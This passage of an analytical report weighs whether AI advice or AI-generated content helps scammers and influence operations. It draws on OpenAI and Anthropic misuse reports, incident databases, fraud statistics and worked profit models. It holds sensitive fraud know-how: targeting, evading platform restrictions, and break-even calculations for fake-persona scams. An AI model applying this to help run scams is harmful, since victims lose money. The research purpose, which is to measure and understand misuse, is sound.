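| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: French agency | Advertising agency | Politics for clients | None reported | At least 8,913 articles | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Malaysian platform | Technology firm | Politics for clients | Targeting by constituency | Rewritten news, dossiers | No real audience found | 2 |
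| OpenAI, June 2026: Data Center Bandwagon | Technology firm | Politics for clients | Campaign planning | Comments, images | Little or none | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2026: Tech and Tariffs | Chinese network | Politics | None on the campaign | Comments, cartoons | Little or none | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2025: Sneer Review | Chinese network | Politics | None reported | Comments | 25,000 TikTok likes, perhaps fake | 3 |
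| OpenAI, June 2025: Uncle Spam | Chinese network | Politics | Best times to post | Posts, profile pictures | Few or no likes | 2 |
| OpenAI, June 2025: VAGue Focus | Chinese network | Intelligence gathering | None on the campaign | Posts, translations | Few replies | 2 |
| OpenAI, Oct. 2025: Nine-emdash Line | Chinese network | Politics | How to gain followers | Posts | Minimal | 2 |
| OpenAI, June 2025: Helgoland Bite | Russian network | Politics | None reported | Articles, posts | 1,755 Telegram subscribers, 27,000 X followers | 2 |
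| OpenAI, Feb. 2026: Fish Food | Russian network | Politics | Plans for campaigns in Africa | Posts | 57 to over 150,000 views a post | 3 |
| OpenAI, Aug. 2026: Burke Institute | Russian network | Politics | None reported | Promotional posts | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | 3 |
| OpenAI, June 2025: STORM-2035 | Iranian network | Politics | None reported | Posts | 150 to 350 views a post | 1 |
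| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Iranian institutions | State bodies | Politics | Campaign plans | Posts in several languages | Several platforms | 3 |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Iranian opposition | Party media staff | Politics | Profiles of people to address | Messages, videos | Its own media and accounts | 2 |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Central African radio | Russian state-aligned | Politics | Which staff to keep | Scripts, posts | Daily broadcasts | 4 |
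| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Emirati campaign | Linked to government officials | Politics | Target lists | Reports, testimony | Several platforms, audience unknown | 3 |

"None reported" means only that the company describes no request for advice. The operator may have made a request that the company left out of its report, or may have asked another company's model.

### The small operators

None of the 30 cases involves a lone person earning money from one invented character, the way the student behind Emily Hart did. Only two cases clearly involve one person, and both are political, one in Kenya and one in Bangladesh. Neither operator is known to have asked for advice.

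The closest match in these reports to Gemini's advice about conservative men is the Nigerian investment scam. Its operators asked ChatGPT for step-by-step advice on using social media advertisements to reach wealthy people in Latin America. They also asked how to hide their location and avoid the platforms' restrictions. They had already chosen their audience, so they needed help with distribution, which sceptics about both advice and content say operators lack. OpenAI doesn't report whether the advertisements ran or whether anybody paid.

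The Telegram bot shows that many people want help with romance scams. Anthropic learned of it from an independent researcher. The bot gave its users access to several AI models and advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", the one best at emotional replies. Users could ask for a compliment to send to a victim, a message suited to a particular stage of the scam, or a better profile picture. The bot's marketing was mostly in Chinese, and its users could write to people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

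More than 10,000 people used the bot each month, but that number doesn't show how much they earned. It would be the same whether one in a hundred of them took 1,000 dollars a month from victims or none of them took anything. The features its seller advertised are more informative. They were replies and pictures rather than plans, which suggests that the seller expected scammers to want content. But a scammer who wanted a plan could ask an ordinary chatbot instead.

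In the influence-for-hire case, Claude ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. It decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a given post, a great many small tactical choices that a person would otherwise have had to make. Anthropic says that the accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but that figure may include many people who never answered. It also says that nothing went viral, which is weak evidence of failure because the operator wanted long-term contact more than viral posts.

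### A false expert in real newspapers

The operation "No Bell" ranked highest of the seven on the Breakout Scale. One ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote long articles on African politics and sometimes pasted in a manager's edits and feedback in Russian. The operation is named after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user said the article was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

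Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. It found his name on 53 articles, including at least one in South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, though ChatGPT may not have written all of them.

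The same user's work failed on Facebook. One of the operation's Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. On Facebook the user had to interest thousands of strangers, while Godsin had to convince only a few editors, who already had readers. A lone operator could easily copy the approach to editors, and a chatbot that suggested it would be giving valuable advice. In this case, though, the guidance OpenAI describes came from the manager.

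Nobody has counted how many people read the articles or believed them. A Category Four rating doesn't depend on how many visitors a site has.

### What the fraudsters earned

The scammers behind "Date Bait", the fake Indonesian dating service, had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take in the final payment. Their messages suggest they were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure.

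The figures are too vague to show what a typical victim lost. The average loss could be anywhere from 300 dollars, if the scammers took 3,000 dollars a day from 300 victims a month, to 1,350 dollars, if they took 9,000 dollars a day from 200 victims a month. One letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to 12,000 dollars. At the exchange rate of early 2026, it was about 1,200 dollars, a tenth of OpenAI's figure.

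Whatever the total was, it had to support a lead-generation team, a reception team and supervisors. ChatGPT's help with their website and accounts probably saved these scammers staff time, but nothing in the case suggests that it brought in more victims.

The outside evidence is better for "False Witness", the network of fake law firms. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers impersonated have publicly warned about it. The scammers mostly had ChatGPT translate their messages, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. Some also used it to make false bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from seeking help.

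These scammers offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to a scam. Such people are unusually good targets because they have been deceived before and badly want their money back. The idea of targeting them could be valuable to a beginner, but recovery scams are a familiar type of fraud, and OpenAI reports no sign that ChatGPT suggested this one.

The most convincing evidence that victims paid comes from "Wrong Number", a scam that offered people money for trivial tasks and then asked them for deposits. Initial deposits could reach several hundred dollars. The scam promised more than 5 dollars for a single TikTok like, although some sellers charge less than 10 dollars for 1,000 likes. OpenAI saw conversations in which victims demanded refunds, so at least some had paid. The network mainly used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and languages such as English, Spanish and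 Swahili, which let its staff work in countries whose languages they didn't know.

The only fraud in Anthropic's September 2026 report is the Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks its AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of roughly 94 each. Users had a limited number of messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio could earn from long conversations without asking for a large payment. Anthropic doesn't report the studio's earnings. An average of 1 dollar per user would have brought in at least 25,000 dollars over those two weeks, and an average of 20 dollars at least 500,000.

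A lone operator could run the conversations but would struggle with the rest of the business. The studio had developers who disguised the apps from Apple's and Google's reviewers, and it paid real people to appear on video calls. The studio used Claude to keep thousands of people talking, and Anthropic describes no request for advice on the scheme.

### Campaigns for paying clients

Some of the political operators worked for clients, so they could earn money without persuading anyone. In the "Trolling Stone" campaign, which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, one user in Pakistan was connected to a for-hire business. The user received instructions for running the campaign and asked ChatGPT to help carry them out. Each fake account was supposed to post 20 times a day, and the client wanted daily progress reports.

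Some of the accounts commented on music posts by *Rolling Stone*'s Argentinian edition to complain about the magazine's coverage of the case, though probably few people reading those posts were looking for that. The campaign's Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers. The campaign was placed in Category Four because its articles appeared on regional news sites, but OpenAI couldn't establish how they got there.

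The French agency, LKM Company, ran a much larger operation. It registered about 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in 2025, gave each its own X account and added more than 250 accounts to post comments. Claude rewrote real news for each country and political leaning, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers. On 11 September 2025, the sites published near-identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

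The agency had tailored its articles to each audience and produced about 127 per site, both of which are easy to do with a model. But Anthropic banned it before it could build an audience, and the sites were also designed to rise in search rankings, which can take a long time.

The Malaysian election platform is the most elaborate attempt to select an audience in these reports. An Istanbul company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a system that combined census data with millions of voter records. The system covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and was designed to find divisions over race, religion and royalty. The company had about 1,000 fake X accounts to spread its messages and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse.

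Anthropic put the platform in Category Two because it found no spread to real communities. A linked YouTube channel had posted a single video. The platform's dashboard showed figures in the millions for one official's account, but the software also let customers order artificial views. The company may have intended those figures for buyers rather than voters. It was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, and Anthropic found no evidence that it won one.

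This case suggests that detailed targeting alone isn't enough to win an audience. The targeting may still have been good, because even a well-aimed message can't reach its audience through fake accounts with hardly any real followers. The news site was also new, with a domain registered only in May 2026.

The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign got little or no response, although its operators had sensible marketing advice. They posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. ChatGPT helped them write and edit reports that recommended believable personas with daily lives, paid advertisements, and repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences.

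But the most detailed of these reports was a strategy for Facebook, while the posts about data centres that OpenAI found were on X. OpenAI describes no Facebook campaign that followed the strategy. The operators may have written the report to impress a client and then done something easier. If so, the failure is weak evidence about the quality of the plan.

### Whether advice went with success

Operators used a model for advice or planning in 14 of the 30 cases, and in at least 13 of those they also had it produce content. Advice here includes any help in deciding what to do, such as when to post or which staff to dismiss. Requests for facts, or for technical help unrelated to the campaign or business, don't count.

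Fraud cases have no common measure of success, but 22 of the influence operations have a Breakout rating. Eleven of those operations got advice from a language model and eleven did not.

| Breakout category | Operations with advice | Operations without |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 5 | 4 |
| Three | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 2 | 1 |

Five of the 11 operations with advice reached at least Category Three, compared with four of the 11 without. A difference of one case is too small to mean anything, and it depends on debatable decisions about which operations received advice. In the Central African, Emirati and Iranian opposition cases, the models' help was closer to management or research than to advice on persuasion. Counting those three as operations without advice removes the small advantage, because three of eight operations with advice then reached Category Three, compared with six of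 14 without.

The two operations that received advice from a language model and were rated Category Four got that rating for other reasons. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic already had a radio station, and the advice in "Trolling Stone" was about fake accounts that hardly anyone noticed.

A few cases come closer to testing specific advice. The Chinese network behind "Uncle Spam" asked ChatGPT for the best times to post to Americans. Meta had pointed out in 2022 that the same network posted during Chinese working hours, when most Americans are asleep, so better timing would have corrected a known mistake. Most of its posts on X still got few or no likes. OpenAI doesn't say whether the network changed its hours.

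The operators of "Nine-emdash Line" asked ChatGPT how to start a TikTok challenge and get other people to post under a popular hashtag about immigration, which OpenAI calls a novel use for the network. ChatGPT suggested an idea, a script, music and pictures. OpenAI found the result on TikTok, so in this case the operators acted on the advice. Most of the operation's posts and accounts got little or no engagement.

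In the operation called "High Five", a Philippine marketing firm asked ChatGPT to read political posts and suggest themes for replies. The firm then posted several hundred comments under one television network's news story to try to flood the discussion. The story had about 23,000 comments, so the firm's were probably 1 or 2 percent of the total, and better themes could not have made up for such a small share.

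This is evidence against a large, reliable benefit from advice, but it can't exclude a moderate one. The operators who sought advice differed in staff, money and aims. Some may have asked because their campaigns were already failing, which would make advice look less useful than it was.

### What operators did after a ban

Some operators tried to return after losing access, which also suggests that they found the tools useful. The firm behind "High Five" apparently tried several times to get back onto ChatGPT. The Russian operators of "Stop News" returned within a year of their first ban and had ChatGPT write video scripts as well as articles. However, both groups mainly wanted content rather than advice.

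Other groups carried on without ChatGPT. The news site Philstar found part of the "Nine-emdash Line" network still posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts, and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. These groups may have switched to other models. If so, they could easily replace any one company's advice, and a small operator could too.

### What the companies can't see

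AI developers see what an operator types but rarely what happens next. Anthropic says that its view of an influence operation ends once the operation goes live, and it then depends on public posts and other companies for information. Private payments are even harder to trace. Anthropic writes that it has not confirmed any successful scams by the recruitment fraudsters, which may be because nobody lost anything or because the losses happened where Anthropic couldn't see them.

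Social media platforms have the rest of the evidence. Meta gave OpenAI the leads for "No Bell" and "Uncle Spam", and removed No Bell's Facebook Pages. But the number of accounts a platform removes is a poor measure of an operation's success. Sam made his money with one account, while the Malaysian platform had about 1,000 accounts with no known audience.

Operations that are banned early look weaker than they would have become. OpenAI says "Sneer Review" was in its infancy when it lost access. The companies also prefer to report notable cases, which makes operations look stronger than they typically are, since a routine scam that used a chatbot for spelling is unlikely to appear. Lone fraudsters may be missing for the same reason. OpenAI says it has banned lone actors attempting fraud, but the cases it describes in detail are mostly networks.

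Much of the evidence on money and reach comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. A scam centre worker who reports a high "kill" value may be trying to please a supervisor, and a firm selling election software wants large numbers on its dashboard. Public engagement counts can be just as misleading. The operators of "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to generate 220 comments for a TikTok video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so nearly all of them may have come from this one group.

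Such tricks can also raise an operation's Breakout rating. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category Three because British websites seemed to have partnered with it. It lowered the rating to Two after the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their material without the site owners' knowledge. The ratings also don't track audience size very closely. The Bangladeshi operator is in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels, while the French agency with 70 sites in about 20 languages is in Category Two.

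The companies also have an interest in what their reports conclude. OpenAI has fairly good evidence that distribution mattered more than AI-written content in its February cases, but that finding is convenient for a company that sells the AI. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. The estimate compares numbers of uses rather than amounts of money saved and lost, and one successful scam can cost more than many correct warnings save.

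OpenAI had reason to make two of the campaigns it reported look dangerous. Accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" falsely claimed that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data, and "Data Center Bandwagon" attacked the data centres on which the company depends. OpenAI still rated both campaigns in the lowest category. Anthropic has an incentive to report dramatic cases because they make it look vigilant, but it has little to gain from showing that Claude made a fraudster rich. Neither company has published the full conversations, so outsiders can't check how good the advice was or count the requests left out of the reports.

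## What incident databases and fraud statistics can show

Incident databases and official fraud statistics cover many more cases than the reports OpenAI and Anthropic choose to publish. The databases collect news stories about harm involving AI, while the statistics count complaints from victims. Both show which frauds people notice, but victims and reporters rarely know whether a chatbot gave the fraudster advice.

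### How the databases collect cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and its editors give each incident a number. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the database as a repository of media reports and notes that reported incidents grew by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same cases, so a rise in fraud that appears in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence. A language model sorts the cases by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. According to the repository, the model's labels match expert consensus about as well as two human experts match each other. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor has a page for each event, with news articles about it and an AI-generated summary.

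*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026. It groups 27 of them (18 percent) under scams and impersonation, and 25 (17 percent) under political influence. Atherton found that impersonation for profit was the largest theme in the batch of 108 incidents from the three months to January.

MIT's tracker has a similar emphasis. Its largest category is "malicious actors", and the vast majority of those cases are classed as "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, this subcategory's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Because the label combines fraud with manipulation, the rise could come from either.

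### How news coverage shapes the counts

Fourteen of the 25 political incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Without those 14, the political share of the batch would fall from 17 percent to 8 percent. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

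Incident databases also reflect what reporters choose to cover. The AI Incident Database's editors acknowledge that deepfake scams, which use realistic fake video or audio, are prominent in the database because they are prominent in the news. Suppose fraudsters use fake video in 1,000 cases and chatbot advice in 100,000, and reporters cover one in 50 of the video cases and one in 10,000 of the advice cases. The database would then contain 20 video cases and 10 advice cases, although advice was a hundred times as common.

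The titles of the 27 scam entries give a rough idea of which uses of AI get into the news.

| What the title describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| Imitation of a real person's face or voice | 20 |
| Other AI-generated pictures, video or speech | 4 |
| A scam network or its software | 3 |
| Advice to the scammer | 0 |

The scammers imitated Dubai's crown prince, Canada's prime minister and two victims' daughters, among others. These people exist, so imitating them doesn't count as using a fake persona here. None of the 27 titles clearly describes an invented person, and none identifies a scammer who worked alone. The clearest persona case in the batch, a four-year catfishing campaign against a Welsh teenager, is in a separate privacy and identity group. So even a large batch of incidents provides very few cases for comparing small operators with large ones.

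A title can also leave out advice that someone received. One of the political entries covers the Chinese campaigns about American AI policy. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT helped plan one of them, but the entry's title mentions only that the accounts used ChatGPT.

The database's editors do record chatbot advice when the crime is violent. Four titles in the same batch concern people who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan attacks or asked it how to conceal a body. Police investigating a stabbing may obtain the suspect's chat history, whereas someone who lost money to a fake celebrity can show a reporter the video but not what the scammer asked a chatbot.

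### The OECD entry on Emily Hart

An incident database can omit a model's advice even when a reporter has seen the chat history, as WIRED's reporter had in the Emily Hart case. The OECD entry's summary describes a student who used Gemini to create a persona aimed at Trump supporters, "with AI-generated images and content", but doesn't mention that Gemini recommended that audience. Both the summary and the explanation of why the case counts as an incident are labelled AI-generated. The OECD says the monitor's contents don't represent its official views.

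The entry's categories don't help either. Only one, "AI system task", covers what the AI did, and its value is "content generation". A chatbot's advice is also generated text, so that label could fit an operator who asked only for advice, one who made only pictures, or one who did both. The business function is "marketing and advertisement", which describes the student's business rather than the AI's part in it. No category records how many people ran the persona. A count of such labels would seem to support the view that cheap content matters most, but only because cases involving advice carry the same label.

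The AI-generated explanation also treats Instagram's ban as confirmation of harm. The ban shows that Instagram considered the account fraudulent, but not how much anyone lost. The entry lists "economic/property" and psychological harm to consumers without separating customers who knew Emily was invented from those who didn't.

### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses rose 26 percent from 2024, to $20.9 billion. The 2025 figures include a new label for complaints related to AI.

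| Type of complaint | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | All losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |

The label applies to any complaint that mentions AI. It could therefore include a complaint about a fake AI trading program that involved no AI, but it would leave out one from someone who chatted with a stranger for weeks and never suspected that ChatGPT wrote the replies.

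For romance scams, the second error is probably much larger. Insiders describe daily use of ChatGPT in scam compounds, yet fewer than 3 percent of romance complaints mention AI. The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

Complaints that mention AI don't consistently involve larger losses. Their average loss is higher than that of other complaints in investment fraud (about $145,000 versus $117,000) but lower in romance fraud (about $30,000 versus $40,000). Neither gap measures how much AI added to losses, because victims are more likely to mention AI after seeing a clumsy fake video than a convincing one.

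The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) has since put losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, far above the FBI's $893 million. The larger figure is almost exactly the FBI's multiplied by 7.1, the ratio of the federation's estimate for all online crime to the FBI's total. The multiplication presumably allows for crimes that victims never reported, but the estimate still starts from complaints that happen to mention AI.

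### Romance-scam losses

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, collects its own fraud reports. According to the FTC (2026), losses to romance scams rose 22 percent in 2025 to $1.48 billion. The agency's consumer alert gives the figure as "$1.48 million", but this must be an error, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* puts the agency's total for the first nine months of the year at more than $1.16 billion.

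The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person. This is presumably the median, since the average for those nine months was nearly $21,000 per report. If so, half of the victims lost less than $2,020, and a minority must have lost very large sums that make up most of the total. Large syndicates are more likely than lone operators to take such sums, so the national total could rise even if small operators earned no more.

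### Other reasons for rising losses

Fraud losses reached $15.9 billion in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is 27 percent more than the $12.5 billion the FTC reported for 2024. Losses to romance scams grew more slowly than the total, although these scams depend on weeks of conversation, which takes much less work with a chatbot. Investment-scam losses rose 39 percent, from $5.7 billion to the $7.9 billion that the FTC reported to Congress. Part of the difference in growth between the two may come from how scams are labeled, since many romance scammers now ask their victims to invest.

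The FTC added 70 data sources and 32 member agencies to its reporting network in 2025, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). More sources can raise the reported total even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

The FTC's figures for 2024 are just as hard to interpret. The number of fraud reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27 to 38 percent. More convincing scams would produce this pattern, but so would a decline in reports from people who had spotted a scam in time.

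Researchers can't attribute part of the rise to AI unless they can estimate how much losses would have risen without it. They could perhaps compare losses across languages, because language models became fluent in English before many smaller languages. Suppose losses rose 22 percent among speakers of a language that models wrote well, and 15 percent among otherwise similar people whose language the models wrote badly. AI would then account for about 7 percentage points of the rise. But this estimate would include every use of AI, and most of the effect might come from better writing rather than advice.

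### Scams with links to AI sellers

Chainalysis, a company that sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, compared scams linked to AI vendors in the public record of cryptocurrency payments with scams that had no such link. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, the linked scams took $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by the rest. Chainalysis thinks the figures suggest "higher operational efficiency and potentially broader victim reach".

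The AI-linked operations also made 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* concludes that AI lets the same operation reach more people and persuade more of them. These figures don't include how many people each operation contacted, so they can't show that scammers persuaded a larger share of them. If both kinds of operation ran for equally long, the AI-linked ones took about half as much per transfer.

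A simpler explanation is that large scam groups adopt AI first because they have the money to buy specialised tools and the staff to run them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 scam operations, AI adds nothing to anyone's income.

| | Large operations, $5 million each | Small operations, $500,000 each | Average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought AI tools | 60 | 40 | $3.2 million |
| Didn't buy AI tools | 44 | 856 | $720,000 |

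The averages match Chainalysis's almost exactly, although large operations earn 5 million dollars and small ones earn 500,000 whether or not they use AI. The averages differ because more than half of the large operations bought the AI tools, while fewer than one in 20 small ones did.

AI may still help scammers a great deal, but this comparison can't show it. Chainalysis could probably test this better with its own data, because cryptocurrency payments are dated. It could measure how each operation's income changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change over the same period at similar operations that hadn't yet paid one. Even then, some groups might buy the tools because they were already growing.

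The comparison is especially weak for small operators. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, has no on-chain link to an AI vendor and would count as not using AI. An on-chain payment also doesn't show whether the vendor supplied advice, text or face-swapping software.

### What a database would need to record

Researchers can estimate the size of some operations from victims' reports. Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, analysed 102,054 reports to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker, a public American website. They linked over 30 percent of the reports to campaigns by finding phone numbers, web domains and email addresses that appeared in more than one report. The largest campaign had 3,809 reports.

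This method could help distinguish large operations from small ones in a database, but it would misclassify some. Many small operators may rent their tools from one supplier and look like a single group. The largest campaign included all 18 types of scam in the study, which seems like a lot for one team. A careful syndicate that keeps changing its phone numbers could look like many small operators.

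Ma and colleagues also recorded which psychological techniques the scammers used, such as urgency or false authority. Each additional technique was associated with a 26 percent higher expected loss. If the techniques caused the higher losses, advice on combining them could be useful to a beginner. But a longer scam gives the scammer more time to use techniques and to ask for money, so the techniques themselves may have had little effect.

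To compare advice with content, a database would need several more fields.

| Field | What editors would record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Operator size | One person, a handful, an organisation or unknown | Small operators may benefit differently |
| Type of AI help | Advice, content, automation, none or unknown | Separates a recommended audience from a picture |
| Source of that information | Chat history, operator's account or a guess from the output | Shows how reliable the coding is |
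| Origin of the main decisions | Operator, chatbot, manager or a copied rival | Helps estimate what would have happened without advice |
| Date of first AI use | Month and year | Allows a comparison before and after |
| Results | Monthly income, paying victims and audience | Measures the change |

"None" and "unknown" have to be separate answers, because a news story may simply leave the advice out.

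Even complete entries wouldn't show whether advice helps, because an AI incident database leaves out scams that didn't use AI, and news stories rarely cover personas that earned nothing. The FBI and the FTC receive complaints about all kinds of fraud, but the victims who complain can't know what a scammer asked a chatbot. AI developers have records of those conversations, and subscription sites such as Fanvue have records of payments. If they matched their records on banned accounts, they could compare the earnings of operators who asked for advice with those of operators who asked only for content. The fairest comparison would be between operators who were earning similar amounts before any of them asked for advice.

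## Advice and content compared in a worked calculation

Nobody has matched chat records with payment records, so the effect sizes used here for advice and content are guesses. The calculation can still show how the two combine and when one matters more than the other.

For fraud with a fake persona:

profit = people reached × share who pay × average payment − costs

| Term | How advice could change it | How content could change it |
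|---|---|---|
| People reached | By picking a group that strangers can reach easily | By supplying more posts, in more languages |
| Share who pay | By picking a character the group likes | Perhaps, through better pictures and replies |
| Average payment | By picking a richer group or a better price | Very little |
| Costs | By avoiding failed attempts | By cutting the time each post or reply takes |

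The first three terms multiply, so doubling all three raises revenue eightfold. Cost savings are more limited, because an operator who spends $60 worth of time a month can save at most $60, however well the chatbot writes. Content can therefore make a large difference to a small operator only through volume.

### Herley's break-even condition

The cost term includes time spent on people who never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, built a simple model of this problem. Suppose a share *d* of a population would pay if a scammer pursued them. Each of these people brings a net gain *G*, and each of the others wastes an effort that costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable if

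d × G − (1 − d) × C > 0

Moving the *C* terms to one side gives d × (G + C) > C, and therefore

d > C ÷ (G + C)

*G* is what remains of a victim's payment after costs, so *G* + *C* is the whole payment. If each lead takes $5 of the scammer's time and a victim pays $500, the scammer profits only if more than 1 percent of leads are likely victims.

Scammers can do better by pursuing only promising people. If they pursue a share *t* of the likely victims and a share *f* of everyone else, the condition becomes

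d ÷ (1 − d) > (f ÷ t) × (C ÷ G)

Good advice about whom to pursue lowers *f* relative to *t*, and automated conversation lowers *C*. In the $500 example, a scammer who learned to ignore nine out of ten false leads, without losing any real ones, would break even at about 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. So would a scammer who pursued everyone but used a chatbot to cut the cost of a lead from $5 to 50 cents. In this example, a scammer who has either good advice or cheap content needs the other less.

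Herley uses the model to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering a reply takes work, so an absurd story saves effort by putting off people who would later become suspicious. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed, and that the crude ones may come from unsuccessful beginners. This is a fair objection to the explanation, but it doesn't affect the break-even condition.

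Sam, the operator of Emily Hart, solved the problem without any such story. He told KQED that the persona received 100 to 300 Instagram messages a day, and he ignored most of them. He made sure only that Fanvue subscribers, who had already paid, got replies. Answering 200 messages at two minutes each would have taken him nearly seven hours. When *C* is close to zero, almost any audience is worth having, and advice can help an operator only by finding a better one. In a romance scam that takes weeks of chat, choosing the wrong audience can use up all the profit.

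A small operator may also run out of money before finding a victim. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Even if a success pays $20,000, the scammer has a 37 percent chance of spending $20,000 on the first 1,000 attempts without finding a victim. Good advice on whom to approach is therefore more valuable to a beginner, who needs an early success, than to a syndicate that can wait.

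### Four versions of one persona

The example below uses round numbers chosen so that an operator with both kinds of help does about as well as Sam says he did. Operators "without advice" can still use search engines and copy rivals.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Followers with neither kind of help | 2,000 | Invented |
| Effect of AI content on followers | 5 times as many | Invented |
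| Effect of advice on followers | 1.5 times as many | Invented |
| Share of followers who pay each month | 0.5% without advice, 1% with it | Invented |
| Average monthly payment | $15 without advice, $20 with it | Invented, but Sam mentioned tips of $10 and $20 |
| Hours of work a month | 60 without AI content, 20 with it | Sam's 30 to 50 minutes a day for the 20, the rest invented |
| Value of an hour | $1 | Roughly what Sam said student jobs paid |
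| Cost of AI content tools | $20 a month | Invented |
| Fees taken by websites | None | Simplification |

These assumptions give the following monthly results.

| Help from AI | Followers | Paying customers | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2,000 | 10 | $150 | $60 | $90 |
| Advice only | 3,000 | 30 | $600 | $60 | $540 |
| Content only | 10,000 | 50 | $750 | $40 | $710 |
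| Both | 15,000 | 150 | $3,000 | $40 | $2,960 |

Advice adds $450 a month for an operator without AI content and $2,250 for one who has it. The second figure is more realistic, since almost anyone can now get AI content. Content adds $620 a month without advice and $2,420 with it.

Advice and content together add $2,870, but there is no single correct way to divide that gain between them. Advice accounts for either 16 or 78 percent of it, depending on which kind of help is counted first. Averaging over the two orders credits advice with $1,350 and content with $1,520.

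Advice and content nearly tie because of the invented numbers, in which advice multiplies revenue by 4 and content by 5. Sam's story is evidence for the last row only, and it is imprecise. ThePrint reports that he made a few thousand dollars a month, while KQED's presenter says he made that much within days. The last row would be the same if advice multiplied revenue by 20 and content by 1, or the reverse, so we can't tell from one successful persona which multipliers are right.

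### When the balance changes

| Situation | Neither | Advice only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | $90 | $540 | $710 | $2,960 |
| Operator already knows the audience, so advice adds 20% to revenue | $90 | $120 | $710 | $860 |
| Extra posts add only 10% to followers | $90 | $540 | $125 | $620 |
| One fiftieth as many followers in every case | −$57 | −$48 | −$25 | $20 |
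| Nobody pays unless the operator has both | −$60 | −$60 | −$40 | $2,960 |
| Advice is wrong and cuts revenue by 80% | $90 | −$30 | $710 | $110 |

Content helps more than advice when the operator already understands the audience, as the propagandists in Kenya and Bangladesh seemed to. If a platform shows people only a few posts from each account, advice helps more, because people won't see the extra posts. If hardly anybody sees the persona, both kinds of help together earn the operator $20 a month, which is consistent with the third view.

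The row in which nobody pays unless the operator has both advice and content is probably closest to Sam's account. His generic pictures had failed, and without an image generator he would have had no pictures of the nurse to show anyone. An operator in that position could correctly say that advice made all the difference, but could say the same of the image generator.

All these figures depend on the gain from advice being permanent. If the operator would have found the same audience alone after two weeks, the advice adds only half a month of the $2,250 monthly difference, or about $1,125 in total, however long the persona lasts.

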